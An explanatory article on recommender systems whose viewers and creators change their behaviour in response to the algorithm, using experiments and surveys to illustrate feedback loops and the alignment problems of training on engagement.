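# Recommender systems whose users adapt to the algorithm, and what they show about aligning systems trained on human feedback

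## How a recommender learns from people who respond to it

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which videos, songs, posts, goods for sale or other items each person sees on a service such as YouTube, Spotify or Amazon, and that learns from how people respond. Viewers are the people who watch, read, listen to or buy the items. Creators are the people and organisations that supply the items and gain when the recommender shows them. "Users" means viewers and creators, and many people are both. Feedback is the behaviour that the service records, such as clicks, likes and watch time. Engagement is the total of that behaviour, and many services try to maximise it. A recommender's policy is the rule it currently uses to choose what to show.

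A recommender fits its policy to past feedback, but people notice the policy and adjust their behaviour. Someone who believes one click on a cat video will fill the feed with cats may scroll past a cat video that looks fun. A creator who hears that the recommender gives replies a lot of weight may end a video with something provocative. The recommender then learns from behaviour that its own policy helped produce.

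### The loop, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommender's code, so outsiders can study a working system in unusual detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the version released in 2025. When a viewer opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from elsewhere. It filters out posts that are older than 48 hours or that the viewer has already seen. For each remaining post, a model predicts the probability that the viewer will engage with it in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying or reposting. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The system then adjusts the scores with multipliers, applies more filters and mixes the top posts with advertisements.

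The weights in that sum determine which behaviour the policy rewards. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 weights default to zero, and X left the real values out of the release. Other releases have included the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like in the 2023 system, and reports that the reply weight was down to 5.0 in the values X published in August 2026.

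Now take an imagined creator, Pavel, who posts a video claiming that cheap sharpeners ruin kitchen knives. For an imagined viewer, Ruth, the model predicts a 1% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 10% of a like. With the 2023 weights, and leaving the multipliers aside, the score is

0.01 × 13.5 + 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.205.

A soup recipe competes for the same slot. Ruth is likelier to like it (20%) and repost it (3%), but less likely to reply (0.5%), and it scores 0.1975. The knife video wins, narrowly. (Had the reply weight been 5.0 and the others unchanged, the soup would have won by 0.155 to 0.12.)

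The policy shows the knife video to Ruth and to a thousand people like her. The video's claim starts an argument, and 3% of them reply instead of the predicted 1%. The platform records this and retrains, which means it fits the model again on data gathered under the current policy and then deploys the result. In the second round, the model predicts a 3% chance of a reply, the score rises to 0.475, and the policy shows the video to far more people. It never showed these viewers the soup recipe, so the platform has no feedback from them to correct its prediction for the recipe. Pavel has seen his numbers and is planning a sequel about washing cast-iron pans with soap. Ruth has seen four arguments about knives today and has stopped replying to them. The second round's data therefore come from a different selection of items and from people who have changed their behavior.

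### The assumption that behaviour depends only on the item

Designers commonly assume that a viewer's response depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call this assumption exogeneity. If it holds, a viewer who skips a video does so because she doesn't want it, and she would have skipped it under any other algorithm too. A platform can then use old data to train any new model. Designers often make a similar assumption about creators. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, point out that common recommender models treat both viewers' preferences and the available content as fixed, and that most simulators leave out creators' decisions.

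Cen, Ilyas and Mądry use a small example to show what goes wrong in training if the assumption is false. A service sorts films into horror and comedy and recognises three types of viewer: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. One viewer likes much of the horror and a few of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classes her as someone who clicks on anything and fills her feed with equal parts horror and comedy. She gets a better feed if she ignores even the comedies she would enjoy, so that the service classes her as a horror fan. The service also gets more clicks, and Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting it never loses from such behaviour as long as its algorithm stays fixed.

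The service can misjudge the effect of a change. Suppose it considers demoting toxic films, which include much of the horror she clicks on. Its data contain no sign that she likes any comedy, so it forecasts a loss of clicks. In fact she would switch to clicking on the comedies, and the service would gain. In the same model, even giving the service a richer set of viewer types can lower its payoff, because the new type may undo the disguise that had benefited both her and the service. These results prove that such errors are possible when a viewer knows the algorithm perfectly, but they don't establish how often real services make them.

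Evaluation suffers too, sometimes even when no one is trying to game the system. The standard method, the A/B test, randomly assigns some viewers to a new algorithm, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the results. If both algorithms retrain on pooled data, each learns from the other's viewers. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this on a large live recommender, in a test that assigned whole countries to one algorithm or the other. The new algorithm boosted recently published content. Among the countries left on the old algorithm, those whose viewing overlapped more with the countries on the new one also engaged more with the boosted content, which suggests that the old algorithm had been learning from the new one's viewers. Separating the data would prevent this but leave each algorithm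 with less to learn from. According to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), that problem is worst when only a small share of viewers gets the new algorithm.

Tests can also end before people have finished responding. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects evidence from industry, cites an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements for several years. The effects after one year could be more than double the effects at two months. Varying the number of advertisements is a cruder change than altering a ranking policy, so the gap may not be the same size for ranking policies. Still, a test lasting a few weeks could easily miss such a slow response.

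### Four ways behaviour can depend on the policy

The simplest is **selection**, which means that only items the policy shows can receive feedback. This happens even if nobody changes. Ruth's record has no feedback on soup because she never saw the recipe. Pavel may make equal numbers of calm and combative videos, but if the policy shows only the combative ones, only those can receive feedback. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) is an early study of the consequence. In its simulations, repeated training on data shaped by earlier recommendations made viewers' behaviour more alike and left some viewers worse off than others.

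A field experiment suggests that a recommender can miss what users like because it rarely shows it to them. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep, for a random tenth of its users. Late-night use among these users rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang think the old policy had shown some viewers too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that it updated when the clips produced the missing feedback. Random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the rise, but the explanation is inferred from which feeds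 changed afterwards and for whom. Some of the same changes would appear if the clips had given viewers a new interest in celebrities.

That would be a case of **changed tastes**, where the policy changes what people want. After a month of knife videos, Ruth may come to care about steel, and she will then watch knife videos no matter who recommends them. Pavel may discover that he likes a fight.

**Reaction** is a change in behaviour caused by what the policy has already shown or rewarded, while tastes stay the same. Dean and colleagues give a toy model of boredom that precisely separates reaction from a change in taste. At each step, a viewer's attention falls by half and then rises by the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is attention multiplied by quality. After a long run of videos of quality 1, attention settles at 2, and the next video of quality 1 gets a watch time of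 2. After a long run of videos of quality 0.5, attention settles at 1, and the same video gets a watch time of only 1. The viewer's taste for good videos is the same in both cases. Pavel reacts when the knife video does ten times as well as his videos usually do and he makes another like it.

**Anticipation** is a change in behaviour based on a belief about how the policy will respond to it. Ruth anticipates when she scrolls past a knife video she would like to watch because she expects that watching it will bring ten more. Pavel anticipates when he reads that replies carry a high weight and ends a video with a question, before any of his videos has gained from one. The behaviour changes even if the belief is wrong. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) distinguish a naive user, who does whatever is best right now, from a strategic one, who also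 considers future recommendations. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes such behaviour among viewers as likely to be "relatively limited", but the 2024 laboratory experiment with a music player weakens that view.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews a different scheme, which sorts six feedback loops mostly by what the prediction affects, such as the population sampled or the outcome itself. Its "adversarial" loop covers people who change their behaviour to get a better prediction, but does not distinguish those who copied something that had worked from those who acted on a forecast. The difference matters to a designer because people can anticipate a new policy as soon as they hear about it, but can react only after it has shown or rewarded something.

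The four are easy to define but hard to tell apart in data. Suppose Ruth used to click on clickbait ten times a week and now clicks twice. The policy may be showing her less of it, or she may have lost her taste for it. She may have learned from repeated disappointments that these titles overpromise, which is reaction. Or she may still be curious but hold back because she thinks a click will bring more clickbait, which is anticipation. Dividing her clicks by the number of times the policy showed her clickbait removes the crudest form of selection, but the other three all appear in the data as clickbait that she was shown and didn't click. Letting Ruth browse in a mode that she trusted not to record anything would separate anticipation from the other two, because her clicks should return only if she had been holding back to avoid more clickbait. Telling a loss of taste from reaction would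 take another test, such as showing her titles with a credible guarantee that the video delivers what they promise.

### Why this is an alignment question

In AI research, alignment means getting a trained system to do what its designers intend. Designers who want a recommender to serve people well face this problem, as a film example by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry shows. The service earns 1 for every click, while the viewer gains 1 from clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 from clicking on one she dislikes. The service records only the click, so a click on a film she dislikes trains it the same way as a click on one she likes.

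Any poor proxy has that defect, but in a recommender the relationship between the proxy and what it stands for can also change. A designer might survey viewers, find that clicks track satisfaction fairly well, and train on clicks. But that finding holds only for the policy in use during the survey. The next policy may change which items people see, what they have learned to distrust, and what they hold back. As Hardt (2026) writes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, "The model moves the data". In his example, a platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, and the prominence raises their watch time, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when drivers jam the road that a traffic app recommended. In either case, the usual response is to retrain and redeploy the model, and whether this process settles anywhere useful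 is a separate mathematical question.

Recommenders are a good case to study because the loop is already running at large scale. The platform in the sleep-reminder experiment has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical feed there has about 400 videos a day. Retraining can be nearly continuous. *TAGR* (2026) describes a recommender for live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that trains on small batches of feedback as they arrive and periodically sends the updated parameters to the servers that choose what people see. People also change the policy by hand, as X did when it cut the reply weight.

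### What would count as evidence

Anticipation differs from other explanations because it depends on a belief about the system, so the cleanest test changes only that belief. An experimenter draws items at random from the same pool for everyone, and tells one group that the system learns from likes and another that it learns from listening time. Alternatively, the experimenter can vary the stake by promising personal recommendations to only one group. Random assignment then rules out selection, tastes and past rewards as the reason for any difference between groups. The 2024 study by Cen and colleagues uses this design. It also explains that a platform's own logs are a poor substitute because a click can come from enjoying an item or from wanting more like it, and the platform can't easily separate the two. With creators, timing can sometimes take the place of an experiment. If they change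 their work after a platform announces a new ranking rule but before the rule has rewarded anyone, past rewards under that rule can't be the cause. Surveys in which people say they train their feeds are weaker evidence, but they are useful for learning why people do it.

An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour. A flat line on a chart doesn't establish one, because people may have stopped changing when they ran out of ideas for what to try, or the recommender may have stopped learning. Luo and colleagues describe an "inaction zone", in which routine feedback contains too little information to justify an update, so the old policy stays in place even when it is wrong. Evidence of an equilibrium has to include tests in which a random sample of creators tries a different length or tone, a random sample of viewers clicks differently, and none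 of them ends up better off. A stable point is a policy that retraining leaves unchanged because it is the best fit to the data it produces. This is a condition on the recommender alone, so a platform could reach a stable point while its creators still had plenty to gain by changing. Both an equilibrium and a stable point can leave everyone poorly served.

A cycle is a sequence of policies and responses that returns to an earlier state instead of settling. X's cut to the reply weight would be part of a cycle if creators responded by dropping their provocations, X then raised the weight again, and the provocations came back. Evidence of a cycle therefore has to include both sides' moves in order and a return to roughly the starting point, preferably more than once. It also has to rule out calendar effects, because viewing habits vary with the week and the season, and Hardt shows that retraining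 in a periodic environment can settle into a periodic path even when nobody makes countermoves. A platform could separate the two explanations by holding its policy fixed in one country while changing it elsewhere. A seasonal pattern would continue in that country, but a cycle that depended on countermoves should die out, provided the country's creators worked mainly for viewers at home.

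## Viewers who act with future recommendations in mind

For their 2024 music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues put the difference between naive and strategic viewers into formulas. Z is the item on offer, B is a way of responding to it (such as watching to the end and pressing like), and U(Z, B) is the enjoyment the viewer gets. A naive viewer chooses the B that maximises

U(Z, B).

A strategic viewer looks ahead over T rounds. She chooses a rule for responding to items, and she picks the rule that maximises the expected total

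E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)].

A viewer's response in the first round can change which items she gets later, so she needs a belief about how the algorithm turns behaviour into recommendations. The formula uses that belief, not the real algorithm, so a viewer can act strategically and still be wrong about how the algorithm works. If there is only one round, the two rules are the same because there are no later recommendations to influence.

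Cen and colleagues give the example of a cat video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching the video is worth 1 to Ruth now. She believes that the platform will then fill her next nine rounds with cat videos, which she will tire of and which will be worth 0.3 per round. If she skips it, she expects her usual mix, worth 0.6 per round. Watching is worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 in total and skipping is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. If only two rounds followed, watching would be worth more, at 1.6 against 1.2. With nine rounds, if she believed that the platform learned only from likes, she could watch without pressing like and still expect her usual mix, for a total of 1 + 5.4 = 6.4.

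A naive viewer would watch in all three cases, so an experiment that varies beliefs or stakes can reveal strategic viewers.

Ruth can press like or withhold it without enjoying the video any less, but if she skips the video, she misses that enjoyment. The two behaviors also affect the platform's data differently. A viewer who uses the buttons to signal what she wants recommended may give the platform better data than a naive viewer would, while a viewer who skips videos she would enjoy hides a taste. Most of the evidence that viewers act with future recommendations in mind concerns the buttons.

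### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196 chart songs in 16 genres, and nothing participants did changed what they heard.

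At the start, the researchers promised a random half of the participants personal recommendations at the end of the study. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone then did a warm-up session with no information about how the algorithm learned. Before the second session, the researchers randomly divided the participants again. They told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and just asked the rest to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Combined with the two incentives, this made six groups.

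| Behaviour in the second session | Likes description | Listening-time description | Promise of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no significant change | no significant change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | no significant change | no significant change | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | no significant change | no significant change | about a fifth shorter |
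| Variation in listening time | smaller, not significant (p = 0.06) | larger, not significant (p = 0.06) | smaller |

The first two columns compare each description with the neutral one, and the last compares people who had the promise with people who didn't.

The paper gives two figures for its headline result. According to the abstract, people given the likes description used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as people given the listening-time description. According to the main text, they rated 80 percent more songs than that same group. The two groups rated 11.7 and 6.4 songs on average, a ratio of 1.83. The 1.9 may come from a regression that leaves out warm-up behaviour, in which the coefficients imply a ratio of 1.88. The comparison combines two effects, because the likes description raised the number of songs rated by about three relative to the neutral description, and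 the listening-time description lowered it by about three.

Among people told that the algorithm used listening time, the expected sign of strategic behavior was greater variation in how long they listened to each song. Someone who wants to teach such an algorithm should stay longer on songs she wants more of and leave the others sooner, which widens the spread of listening times without necessarily changing the average. The spread did widen, but the result isn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

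The promise of recommendations instead made people move through the songs faster. Since a session always lasted five minutes, they also heard more songs and had more chances to press a button. They rated a larger share of the songs too, but in the paper's regression without warm-up controls that increase is not distinguishable from zero. The clearest effect was therefore on pace. Participants gave up some listening to react to more songs, as the formula predicts for people who expect something in return, though the mention of music discovery may also have put some of them in a mood to browse.

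The two treatments also seem to have affected different people. The share of participants who rated one song or none was 15% with the neutral description, 4% with the likes description and 23% with the listening-time description, so being told what counted led some people to start using the rating buttons and others to stop. The promise left that share about the same, but it raised the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%. Its effect on ratings was also larger among people who used music recommenders more than once a week (4.7 extra songs, compared with 1.5 for the rest). Cen and colleagues had expected younger people to be more strategic. They found effects both above and below age 35, although the promise produced many more quick skips among the younger participants.

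Cen and colleagues argue that the results can't be explained mainly by participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Each participant saw only one version of the incentive, which made the hypothesis hard to guess, and the promise didn't specify which behaviour the algorithm used. It still raised clicks on pause, back and the song's timeline, which no instruction had mentioned. Participants given the listening-time description also liked fewer songs, although the description didn't mention likes. Cen and colleagues also cite the narrower spread of listening times among participants given the likes description, but that is one of the two results that were no longer significant after the correction.

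The descriptions changed behaviour about as much among people who weren't promised recommendations as among people who were. That is hard to explain as purely strategic behaviour, because a strategic listener who expects no recommendations has no reason to care how the algorithm learns. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought their habits from Spotify, and that most of them assumed likes count for more than listening time whatever the researchers said. Participants may also have been trying to help. Someone who hears that a study of popular taste relies on likes may press like more often out of courtesy. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a difference between the two groups as large as the whole effect of the likes description.

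The effect of the descriptions therefore shows that people's behaviour depends on their beliefs about the algorithm, which contradicts the assumption that a response depends only on the item. The effect of the promise is better evidence that people act for the sake of later recommendations. The study didn't test whether strategic participants got recommendations they liked better. It also told participants what the algorithm took into account, whereas on most platforms people have to work that out from experience.

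### What people say they do on their own feeds

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The individual answers are more informative. One participant hated the Blink-182 song that came up in the study but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another kept many YouTube accounts so that links from friends wouldn't affect the main one. Several used private browsing to look at things without affecting their recommendations.

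Other surveys found similar shares. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 US TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they act to shape their future feed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 53.0% of TikTok users and 54.3% of Netflix users said they use the thumbs buttons to get more or less of certain content. In the same study, 50.9% of TikTok users and 31.1% of Netflix users said that when they see content they don't want in future, they scroll past it faster than they otherwise would or change how they treat other items.

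These numbers don't show how many viewers mislead the platform, since many people take a thumbs-up to be a way of telling it what to show more of. Haupt and colleagues came closer to asking about hidden tastes with a question about an imaginary private mode, in which TikTok would learn nothing from what people watched. Of the 100 respondents, 28 said they would watch differently. Nine would watch things they now avoid because these would clog the feed, and another nine would explore more. The remaining ten would watch things they don't want to be associated with, which may have more to do with embarrassment than with recommendations. Another 14 respondents said they would change nothing because they would lose personalisation, so they too understood that their behaviour trains the feed.

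Surveys can also miss strategic behaviour that people don't notice in themselves. In the music-player study, participants who said they hadn't changed how they interacted still pressed the buttons more when given the likes description and less when given the listening-time one.

Peng and colleagues mainly set out to test "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person after reading that person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins' answers greatly overstated how strategic these people were. For Netflix, 99.5% of the twins' answers indicated using the thumbs buttons to steer recommendations, compared with 54.3% of answers from the people they imitated. A platform that tested a new policy on such simulated viewers would expect far more strategic behavior than people report.

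### Why viewers exaggerate what sets them apart

When viewers know that a platform is trying to infer what type of person they are, those it could mistake for another type have the most to fear. Haupt and colleagues show this with a signalling game, a model in which one side knows something about itself and the other must infer it from actions. The platform first commits to a rule that uses viewing counts to choose what kind of content to serve later. During a learning phase, it then offers a new viewer a mix of every kind, and she decides how much of each to watch. After that, the platform serves her the kind its rule selects.

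A viewer gains 1 from watching an item she likes, loses 1 from watching an item she dislikes and gets 0 from skipping. If she likes a share θ of some kind of content and plans to watch a share a, her expected enjoyment in the learning phase is proportional to

2 × min(θ, a) − a.

This rises until a reaches θ and then falls at the same rate. A viewer who ignores the future therefore watches exactly what she likes, and the platform assumes that everyone does. Haupt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this can't be an equilibrium once viewers care enough about the future. A viewer who pretends to have different tastes gives up some enjoyment only during the learning phase, but she keeps the better feed for as long as she uses the service.

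The main example has a majority, a minority and three kinds of content, say football, pop songs and morris dancing. Both groups like nearly all the pop songs. Majority viewers also like football but never morris dancing, while minority viewers like nearly all the morris dancing but never football. The learning phase is so short that someone who watched everything on offer would watch, on average, a third of an item of each kind. The platform then serves morris dancing to anyone who has watched some, and to anyone who has watched neither football nor pop. Everyone else gets football.

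If a minority viewer watches everything she likes, the pop songs add about 0.33 to her enjoyment in the learning phase. But she has a 20% chance of watching a pop song without having come across any morris dancing, and then the platform will send her football. Haupt and colleagues make the future twice as important as the present, so this risk lowers her expected total enjoyment by about 0.41, and she does better to skip the pop songs. Majority viewers have almost nothing to gain from pretending, and in the example they watch just what they like.

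The burden therefore falls on the minority, whose members give up songs they enjoy so that the platform will recognise them. Their choices also make the platform's data misleading, because they appear to dislike pop. The platform could have served pop songs to everybody and pleased nearly everyone nearly as well, and nobody would have had a reason to pretend to dislike them.

Haupt and colleagues also have minority viewers exaggerate by watching morris dancing that they don't like. Under the rule just described, this gains them nothing, because the platform already recognises a viewer who avoids football and pop as part of the minority. It would help on a platform that recommended morris dancing only to viewers who had already watched some. The form the exaggeration takes depends on how the platform classifies a viewer with an empty record. In the example, an empty record points to the minority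 only if the minority makes up at least about 42% of viewers, so the argument for skipping pop doesn't necessarily apply to a very small group.

Exaggeration also harms other members of the same group. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of viewer, a member would be at least as well off if everyone else in her group watched honestly. The more the others exaggerate, the more extreme the platform takes the group's tastes to be, and the harder it is for someone with moderate habits to be recognised as a member. All this happens in a model where the platform's goals match its viewers' exactly and its only error is to take their behaviour at face value.

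The model assumes viewers know the platform's rule precisely, which real viewers don't. The survey gives some idea of how they would act on cruder beliefs. Haupt and colleagues asked what people would watch if they wanted less make-up content, and most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half of the explanations relied on gender associations. Signals like these would make viewers look more stereotypical than they are, as the theory predicts. But the survey didn't observe behaviour or compare minority viewers with others, so the claim about which viewers bear the burden is still theoretical.

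### Viewers who steer other people's feeds

Viewers can also use likes to influence what other people are recommended. This is possible because many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will enjoy from the behaviour of people with similar records. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 platform users, 32 of whom said they had deliberately engaged with content, or held back from it, to influence what others see. Readers on TikTok have also organised campaigns to promote authors from marginalised groups whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

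Fedorova and colleagues ask when such a campaign would work. Their recommender starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. It can't learn every entry, so it summarises the table as a few broad patterns of taste and loses the weakest. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

In a toy version of the mechanism, nine readers each give a rating of 1 to the same four popular books, and four other readers give a rating of 1 to a single niche book. The strength of the first pattern is the square root of 9 × 4, or 6, and the strength of the second is the square root of 4 × 1, or 2. If the recommender loses every pattern weaker than 2.3, it can't detect what the niche readers like and recommends popular books to them. If three of the nine mainstream readers then give the niche book a rating of 0.9, whatever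 they think of it, the strength of the second pattern rises to 2.34, and the recommender detects it and recommends the niche book to the niche readers.

The campaign can fail if participants rate the niche book too highly or if too many people take part. If the three rated it above 1, the recommender would estimate that they preferred it and start sending it to them. If all nine rated it 0.9, the strength of the second pattern would drop to 1.8, because the niche book would look like another book that mainstream readers enjoy. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an effective amount when one exists, but it requires participants to share information and coordinate, both of which may be hard for a loose movement on social media.

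In this model, majority viewers distort their behaviour, so they take on some of the burden that the minority carries alone in Haupt and colleagues' model. The platform also gains, whether it cares about accuracy or engagement, because niche readers get better recommendations and the campaigners supply more engagement. A campaign that its members regard as a protest can therefore benefit the platform, which then has little reason to discourage it.

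Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using real records from Goodreads, a site where people log the books they read. They fine-tuned a small language model to recommend young-adult books from 2015 based on what people had read before. They then altered the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, adding to each record one of ten niche books and one, three or seven older books by the niche authors. Recommendations to the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the mainstream audience, so the simulation is better evidence about whether the mechanism can work in a realistic recommender than about whether campaigns on TikTok have succeeded.

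When a platform tries to learn from likes, a like can also mean that the user wants other people to see the item. Peng and colleagues found a related but less common motive. About 11% of people on TikTok and 7% on Netflix said they watch or like things they don't particularly enjoy, to be polite or to support the creator.

### How Google measured what searchers had learned

Users can react to a system without planning to influence it. Researchers have measured such reactions on a live service, with much better controls than any survey has. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google tracked people learning to ignore or trust the adverts on its search pages.

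Showing one group more adverts for three months and tracking the gap in clicks with a group left alone does not reliably measure learning. The extra adverts also have a large immediate effect on clicks, and the size of this effect drifts with the season and with other changes to the system. The drift can easily be larger than the slower effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to remove the drift by statistical modelling, so they changed the experiment.

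The researchers gave one group the new treatment for the whole period. (They actually assigned browser cookies, which Google used to identify searchers.) Every day they also drew a fresh random group from a large pool that normally got the old treatment, and gave it the new treatment for that day only. Both groups saw the same system on the same day, so the only systematic difference was that one had months of experience with the new treatment and the other had almost none. Any gap in their willingness to click therefore had to come from that experience. As a second check, the researchers ended the study by giving the long-term group and its original control group identical treatment, so any difference that remained was also something people had learned.

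Hohnhold and colleagues used the daily comparison to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and flattened out, roughly along the curve

L × (1 − e^(−rt)),

where t is time, L is the eventual change and r is the speed of learning. A single value of r fitted all ten reasonably well. The changes differed in where people ended up, then, and hardly at all in how quickly they got there. These are averages over large groups, so they don't show that any one person learns so smoothly.

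*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more or less willing to click on adverts depending on how relevant earlier adverts had been and how good the pages they linked to were. On phones, this learned effect was strong enough that Google cut the number of adverts by about half over two years. The company says the cut was good for both its business and the people searching.

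People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, and the experiment may have picked up something about them rather than learning by users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that there is no reason for such a bias to vary with the quality of the adverts. They also ran some checks that should show no effect, and others in which a stronger treatment should produce a stronger effect.

The design separates the effect of what people have learned from the effect of what they are seeing today. By itself it can't separate reaction from anticipation, which look alike here, as they did in Ruth's clicks on clickbait. Reaction is much more likely, though. Search adverts depend heavily on what someone has just typed, so people have less to gain from trying to steer them. The link with past quality is also what we would expect if people had only learned what a click tends to lead to.

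Anticipation can also be much faster. People in the music-player study changed their behaviour within a five-minute session, before any recommendation had rewarded them, whereas Google's treatments usually ran for about three months. Cen and colleagues leave field experiments on real platforms to future work, but the difference in speed suggests how to run one. A platform could show a random half of its viewers an accurate notice about which signals its recommender uses, and keep the recommender the same for everyone. For the first few items after the notice, both halves would have the same past experience and the same kind of feed, so any difference in behaviour would have to come from the notice. After that, the comparison would get harder to interpret, because viewers who had changed their behaviour would start to get different recommendations.

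## Creators who change their work to suit the ranking

A creator who wants the recommender to show their work to more people can make more of it or make something different. They can also game the ranking, which means raising an item's score without raising its value to viewers. Each response affects the recommender's training data differently.

Suppose Pavel, the imagined maker of knife videos, starts posting twice as many. More videos then compete for the same number of places in people's feeds, so each gets fewer views and less feedback. But whatever the model has learned about who enjoys knife videos is still true. If Pavel switches to cast-iron pans instead, the model has very little data for predicting who will watch. Its predictions will be poor at first and should improve as feedback comes in. Meanwhile, its predictions about knife viewers become outdated, because it gets feedback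 on fewer new knife videos.

Now suppose Pavel keeps making knife videos but ends each one by asking viewers which knife they use. Replies triple, though nobody enjoys the videos any more than before. The platform records the replies correctly, retrains its model, and soon predicts them well. Its error rates therefore don't reveal that replies no longer track enjoyment as they used to. More data of the same kind won't fix this, and a more accurate model will just be better at finding videos like his.

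Any of the three responses can come from either reaction or anticipation.

### Making more

The strongest evidence is about how much creators post, because a platform can give randomly chosen creators more attention and then count their posts. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, the researchers multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from a random third of these users by 16, which moved the tweets up other people's timelines. They then tracked what all the users did in the two weeks after the boost ended.

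During the boost, boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the control group. But the extra attention was very uneven, and the median was 8 in both groups. Over the next two weeks, boosted users posted an average of 0.66 more tweets than the control group, which averaged 38.3, an increase of 1.7%. They also spent about 1% more time on Twitter.

These averages are small, but responses vary a lot between users. Mummalaneni and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how different users respond to one extra like, retweet or reply. The average user spends 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. Each of the most responsive 1% spends at least 2.12 more minutes, about 19 times the median response. These users tend to have older accounts, more followers and fewer active days than others. For at least a quarter of users,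 the estimated effect on time spent is slightly negative.

The same method implies that the average user writes one more tweet for every 24 extra engagements, and the median user one more for every 111. A simpler calculation, which divides the difference in tweets between the two groups by the difference in engagement, gives nearly 700 extra engagements per additional tweet. It gives most weight to the users who gained the most engagement, and someone who already gets thousands of likes probably cares little about one more. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but on either calculation most people hardly respond. Twitter also couldn't get the same increase from everyone at once because, as the researchers point out, multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of tweets unchanged.

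The experiment shows users reacting to a reward they had already received. Nobody told them about the boost, and they couldn't see how many people their tweets had reached, only the likes, retweets and replies. Some may have concluded that Twitter now favoured them and posted more to take advantage of it. If so, they based that belief on the earlier reward, and the boost was over by the time the researchers counted the extra tweets.

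People can also react to other people's success. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment on a large video platform that the paper calls Platform V. For eight days in January 2021, the recommender withheld the videos of a random 15% of the most-followed creators from a random tenth of users. The withheld creators made up less than 0.05% of all creators on the platform, but the average popularity of the creators recommended to these users fell by about a quarter. Compared with a control group, these users spent 1.34% less time watching videos and uploaded 2.71% more videos of their own.

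These users hadn't become more popular, and their new videos didn't get more engagement, so greater rewards can't explain the extra uploads. Zeng and colleagues think that a feed full of stars makes the competition look too strong and discourages people from posting. Or people who watched less may have had slightly more time to film. A platform could misjudge such a change by comparing the two groups' watch time, because the extra videos could reach viewers in both groups. The comparison would include the watch time lost by withholding the stars but miss most of what the new videos added.

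If the discouragement explanation is right, the response is close to anticipation, because creators who post more when the competition looks weaker are guessing how many people will see their posts. But the experiment changed what people saw without giving them any information about how the recommender ranks videos. It is therefore evidence that creators reacted to the attention other creators appeared to be getting.

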